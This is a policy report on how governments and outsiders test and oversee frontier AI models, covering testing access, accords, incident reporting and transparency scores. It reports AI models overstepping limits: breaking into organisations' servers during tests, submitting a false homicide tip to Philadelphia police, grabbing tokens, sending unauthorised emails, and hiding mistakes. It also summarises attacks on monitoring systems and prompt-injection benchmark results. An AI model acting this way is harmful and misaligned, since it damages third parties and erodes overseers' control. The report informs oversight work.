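The dispute affected the two models differently. AISI could use Opus 5.5 as an ordinary customer once it was on sale, but only with the public safeguards in place and too late for the developer to fix any problems before launch. Mythos 5.1, the strongest restricted model, never went on general sale, so AISI could not get access that way. British officials responsible for protecting hospitals and power stations therefore had no way to measure what it could do to those facilities.

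AISI's skills and budget made no difference to this. A tester that relies on another country's consent can lose access for reasons unrelated to its work, and it may feel pressure to avoid findings that would annoy the companies or government it depends on. There is no public evidence that AISI has given in to such pressure. When Bloomberg asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reports.

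A British law could require developers to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain. That would give AISI a firmer basis for testing consumer products. It would not help much with models offered only to Americans, and a company that faced both a British demand to submit its model and a US ban on exporting it would probably stay out of the British market.

### A budget one-eighth the size

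CAISI, the public testing centre in the United States, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its UK counterpart, AISI, according to the Associated Press. That puts AISI's budget at roughly $80 million, even though most of the leading developers are in the United States and none are in the UK.

The figures omit some US spending on testing, because the NSA does part of the work and its spending on AI assessments isn't public. But the NSA concentrates on hacking and keeps its results secret, so its spending doesn't replace a civilian centre that could examine biological risks and publish its findings. The Congressional Research Service noted that the June order relies on existing funds and leaves the resources for its benchmarking unclear. OpenAI has itself asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

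### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that companies should adopt. They should monitor models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that staff fix any problems.

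The accord applies during training, earlier than the tests under the June order. It covers alignment as well as misuse, and calls for companies to ensure that their models do not accidentally hack into other systems. A company that followed it strictly might have caught some of the summer's incidents before they affected other people's computers.

But the accord contains no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they must apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". He also told reporters that companies understood they had to "self-police", according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

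None of the four layers requires a government test. A company could hire a friendly auditor, limit what the auditor sees and still claim to have followed the accord. Auditors' reports go to the company's board, so neither the public nor CAISSI would necessarily learn of a failure.

### Incident reports and what is binding

Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate AI policy. Within a week, the group announced that companies must report security incidents involving their models and repair the damage. It described this as a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The group did not specify in its announcement how officials would check compliance or what would happen to a company that failed to report an incident.

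The demand followed news that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the agents did not compromise its systems. Officials want prompt reports of such incidents because an agency has little reason to suspect an AI test when a form looks like an ordinary application.

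On 17 October the group's head, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, still described compulsory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). His remarks suggest that the earlier announcement was a firm demand not backed by a specific law. The government has not identified a penalty for refusing, but companies may well comply because it can pressure them in other ways.

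The table separates the voluntary arrangements from the binding ones.

| Arrangement | What it asks of developers | Legally binding on them? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's testing agreements | Access to models before and after release | No company has to sign one |
| Framework under Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days' access to covered models | No |
| White House accord | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | No |
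| October demand for incident reports | Prompt reports and repairs | Officials call it a duty but have specified no sanction |
| California's SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes, with civil penalties |
| Federal export controls | No access for the people named in an order | Yes, while an order is in force |

California normally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, but Jones Day's *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards For Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (2025) notes that they have only 24 hours to alert the authorities if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A comparable federal duty may follow. The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make its recommendations.

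## What outsiders can learn about each setting

Most of what government testers and state officials learn about AI models stays confidential, including the risk summaries that California receives under SB 53. Everyone else relies on six main sources, most of which cover consumer products better than internal or military use.

| Source | Channels it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use | Consumer products; restricted models for vetted users only | Unreleased models, and what other people do with the same model |
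| Independent benchmarks | Models on general sale, often through the developer interface | Models that testers can't get, and parts of the finished app |
| System cards | Models at release, sometimes with a short account of internal use | Later changes, and anything the developer leaves out |
| Company risk reports | Internal use and released models | Risks outside the scope that the developer chose |
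| Incident disclosures | Internal tests and internal use | Incidents that the developer hasn't found or doesn't publish |
| Leaks, journalism and court cases | Any channel, including the military | Most technical detail, and uses that nobody talks about |

### Benchmarks, system cards and risk reports

Gray Swan, the security company that attacked Fable 5.1's filters on Anthropic's behalf, launched a public tracker of AI hazards in December 2026 to bring together independent test results. Most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests, as iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* points out. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's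 open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan is also developing benchmarks with Nvidia, which could be a conflict of interest, but Nvidia's poor score suggests the partnership didn't soften the results.

Such comparisons include only models that the testers can use. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in November, Fable 5.2 took first place on Artificial Analysis's overall index while OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. The public knows that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing, but a tester without OpenAI's approval can't find out how many another model would have found under the same conditions.

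System cards fill some of this gap because developers can test versions that nobody else has. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 covers safety tests before release, responses to requests that break the usage policy, and attempts to cheat on tasks. It also includes the company's first detailed assessment of the models' alignment. But the developer picks the tests and writes up the results. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), almost all leading developers publish capability scores, but testing for responsible AI is not keeping up.

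The most convincing passages in a system card are often the ones that embarrass the developer. Fable 5's card, for example, disclosed the hidden filter on AI development. However, a card usually comes out when the developer announces or releases a model, which is too late to alert outsiders to internal use in the preceding weeks.

Company risk reports can reveal more about how models behave in internal use. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 disclosed that the model had aggressively acquired authentication tokens, which give access to accounts and services, during internal pilot use and had sent unauthorised emails in rare cases. However, these reports can be narrow in scope. In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its models posed no significant risk of sabotage, meaning harmful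 actions by the models themselves. The report did not cover cases in which people intend the harm, so readers would have learned little from it about the risk of a rogue employee.

Outsiders sometimes check these accounts. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic gave METR internal documents and answered its questions about sabotage risk. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Such reviews are much better evidence than a company's word, but the company decides who gets access and for how long.

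Developers also publish figures about their internal use of AI. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its research and development, up from almost nothing in February, and that about 30,000 AI agents were working inside the company at any time. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* explains that "leads" means Claude takes a task from a general instruction to a finished result, while a person mainly reviews and approves the work. These figures give outsiders a rough idea of the scale of internal use, but outsiders would need error rates and details of the human reviews to judge how safe it is.

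### Two scores for disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates how much developers disclose about their main models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and its use after release. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled the information for the other six, including Anthropic.

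The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and how people used the models and what effects this had. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model trained on the test questions may score higher than its abilities warrant.

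The fall in the average score overstates how much less companies disclosed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators, made several existing ones harder to satisfy, and scored some secretive companies for the first time. But new entrants can't explain the whole decline, since OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29.

A high score means that a company has published a lot, not that its model is safe or good. A company can get credit for disclosing how long it keeps users' data even if its staff ignore the policy. The index also covers only one flagship model per company, so a developer could score well without disclosing anything about a stronger model that only its staff can use. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Claude 4 for Anthropic and o3 for OpenAI, both long out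 of date.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks companies directly about "broad internal deployment", meaning wide use by a company's own staff. It published answers from a survey round that covered OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. xAI did not respond for the later July 2026 edition.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
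| Did outside safety tests take place before or after broad internal deployment? | One company said after, another said before, and another said before for three kinds of test |
| What safety testing does the company require for broad internal deployment? | OpenAI referred to its framework for "Critical" models; another company had no formal risk management requirements; another required the same effort as for external release |
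| Which safeguards does the company require? | One chose misuse filters and limits on access to helpful-only models; another chose the access limits and 30 days of logs; another called its approach "nuanced" |

OpenAI answered that models at or approaching the Critical level would need extra safeguards during development, and that it had no models at that level. Outsiders can learn from this answer what OpenAI planned to do with more dangerous models, but not what testing it required for the models its staff were already using.

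The survey has led companies to put some of their practices on record, and their answers differ enough to be useful. But the companies are describing their own rules, and the institute can't observe whether staff follow them. For example, a company could truthfully report that it logs everything and still take months to read the logs.

The Future of Life Institute also grades companies in its *AI Safety Index*. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers used 37 indicators, mostly based on public documents, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Five of the nine companies completed the institute's survey. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest grade for information sharing, a B+, but a D+ for existential safety, which concerns preparations for the most extreme risks.

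### Seven chatbots and an election

Outsiders can test consumer products, but even there they may find it hard to tell what they have measured. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned a test of seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features in Google Search. The testers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, to reflect what voters search for, and covered 63 close races. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers, according to IFPG's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026).

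NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of chatbot answers about how to vote in an October sample were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline or make a similar mistake. About one in three of Claude's answers were inaccurate or out of date, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan that were later than the real ones.

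Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of the research through an API, so some of Claude's key safeguards may have been inactive. IFPG replied that in a separate internal study it had found Claude's API answers comparable to those from the web interface.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. If an app looks up a deadline on a state website while the API answers from the model's memory, the same model could be right in the app and wrong through the API. IFPG's comparison is evidence that this didn't explain Claude's poor result, though outsiders need the data from that internal study to judge its strength. Anthropic could help settle this by asking its own app the same questions and publishing the answers.

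Testers use APIs because they need to ask so many questions. A person typing one question a minute into the apps would need about 63 weeks, at 40 hours a week, to collect 151,872 answers. Anthropic and OpenAI also used APIs when they tested each other's models in 2025, and they relaxed some of the filters for the tests, according to Anthropic.

The same dispute arose in 2024, when about 50 experts tested five models through their APIs and rated half the answers to election questions inaccurate. The testers acknowledged in *AI doesn't have all the answers* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) that APIs don't always give the same answers as chatbots. According to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*, Meta called the findings "meaningless" because Llama 2 was a model for developers and Meta's consumer product mostly referred people to official sources.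 But other companies had built public chatbots on Llama 2, so voters could still encounter its mistakes.

Testing the apps by hand causes different problems. In 2024, CBS News asked ChatGPT about a North Carolina voting rule and got the right answer on one computer and one phone but the wrong answer on another phone (*ChatGPT gave incorrect answers to questions about how to vote*). Products can also change during a study. CyberScoop describes a study in which Google's AI wrote summaries for election questions in the first round but, at least in private browsing mode, gave only links by the second.

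Error rates also depend on the questions and on what counts as an error. The start-up Forum AI found at least one factual error in almost 40% of chatbots' election answers, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. IFPG found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers across all its questions. Both figures could be correct, so neither is a general error rate for chatbots. Comparisons within one study are more reliable. For example, IFPG found that the products failed to answer 32% of its voting questions in Spanish and 14% of the same questions in English.

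### A false tip in Philadelphia

Internal use is much harder to observe, and sometimes the developer doesn't know what its own models have done. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a Philadelphia police web form for tips about unsolved murders. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to have seen someone who matched a description.

Anthropic was having Claude invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It told Claude never to log in, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Claude's false tip about the murder went to spam and never reached the homicide investigators.

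| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it and stops the testing process | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The police announced the incident shortly before Anthropic published its report, citing "full government transparency and accountability", according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. They had held the tip in their records since July but had no reason to suspect that an AI company had sent it. They called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Most of that delay passed before Anthropic discovered the tip, and the company then took another nine days to tell the police.

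On 23 July, only five days after the tip, Anthropic began looking for problems in a different place, the transcripts of its cybersecurity tests. It stopped all such tests the same day. The review covered more than 141,000 test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the three had noticed before Anthropic contacted them.

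That review had missed a batch of transcripts. In September, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system in January, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Incident databases can repeat such omissions. The OECD entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers three organisations and dates the break-ins between April and July 2026, so it omits the January case.

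Anthropic then looked beyond cybersecurity tests, which is how the Philadelphia tip came to light. Its report of 9 October describes unintended actions in tests and internal use (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). When a university's online tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in one of the tool's scripts and used it to run commands on the university's server. Other models used access tokens to get information that normally costs money, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and said it would keep reviewing transcripts and report further cases.

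Anthropic also briefed the White House and notified the government agencies involved, but the public still can't examine every case independently. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) mentions another government website that received forms from Claude. Anthropic did not name the website, so the public has only the company's account of that case. Philadelphia's police could confirm their part of the story because they had the submission and its time.

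Haiku 4.5 was an ordinary public model, so anybody could have tested it and discovered that it sometimes submits forms it shouldn't. They would still not have known that Anthropic was running it on random websites, or that the model had contacted the police.

Counts of disclosed incidents are a poor way to compare companies, because a company that searches its logs carefully and publishes what it finds will appear to have more incidents than one that never looks. Companies also have no common standard for which incidents to disclose. In September, OpenAI voluntarily published six previously unreported incidents, including cases where models hid mistakes and sought credentials without permission.

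### Leaks and journalism

Journalists and leakers can reveal what neither a developer nor its customers want to disclose. Most public knowledge of Claude's reported wartime uses came from journalists, and former officials told the Associated Press about pressure on CAISI after the centre stopped publishing its reports. Leaks also expose companies' internal work. Delaney and Acharya cite a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and obtained details of how its researchers design models.

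Evidence from journalists' sources is patchy. A source may know that an analyst used Claude but not which version, what the analyst asked, or whether anyone acted on the answer. Sources willing to talk about a classified network are also hard to find, because they could go to prison. The absence of stories about a military use is therefore weak evidence that it isn't happening.

### Does wide public use improve oversight?

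About half of US adults use AI chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them every day, according to a June 2026 Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections*. With so many people using the products, some find faults that the developer's testers missed. Reporters can also try the products themselves. NPR journalists asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for, and all five refused at first. When the journalists claimed to be in a hurry, all except Gemini produced a list.

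Publicity can also lead companies to fix their systems. In late October, the monitoring group NewsGuard found that Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews had repeated a false allegation about a Senate candidate. Google and Microsoft said their systems had since updated, and when AFP tried the tools later, they cited fact-checkers. It is hard to tell how much NewsGuard's test contributed, because journalists had also widely debunked the claim by then.

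Users can't report faults in a version they don't have, and their experience with the one they use may mislead them about it. Someone whose chatbot gets a registration deadline wrong may find it hard to believe that another model from the same company has broken into a server. Delaney and Acharya argue that policymakers debate chatbots and deepfakes while the real frontier stays hidden, but they offer no data on how policymakers form their views.

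The surveys also don't show whether people judge all AI by the products they know. Pew measured how many people use chatbots. The Ipsos polls in Stanford HAI's report asked people whether they had a good understanding of AI, which measures their confidence. The public and legislators plausibly do judge all AI this way, but good evidence is lacking. Researchers could test the idea by showing some legislators an ordinary chatbot and others a published account of an internal incident, then asking both groups what they think unreleased models can do.

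Outsiders can learn the most about other channels from public use when the models share weights. Faults that users find in Fable 5.2, for example, probably exist in Mythos 5.2 too, unless the filters cause them. Outsiders can't make the same inference about ChatGPT Mil because the Defense Department hasn't said which GPT model it contains.
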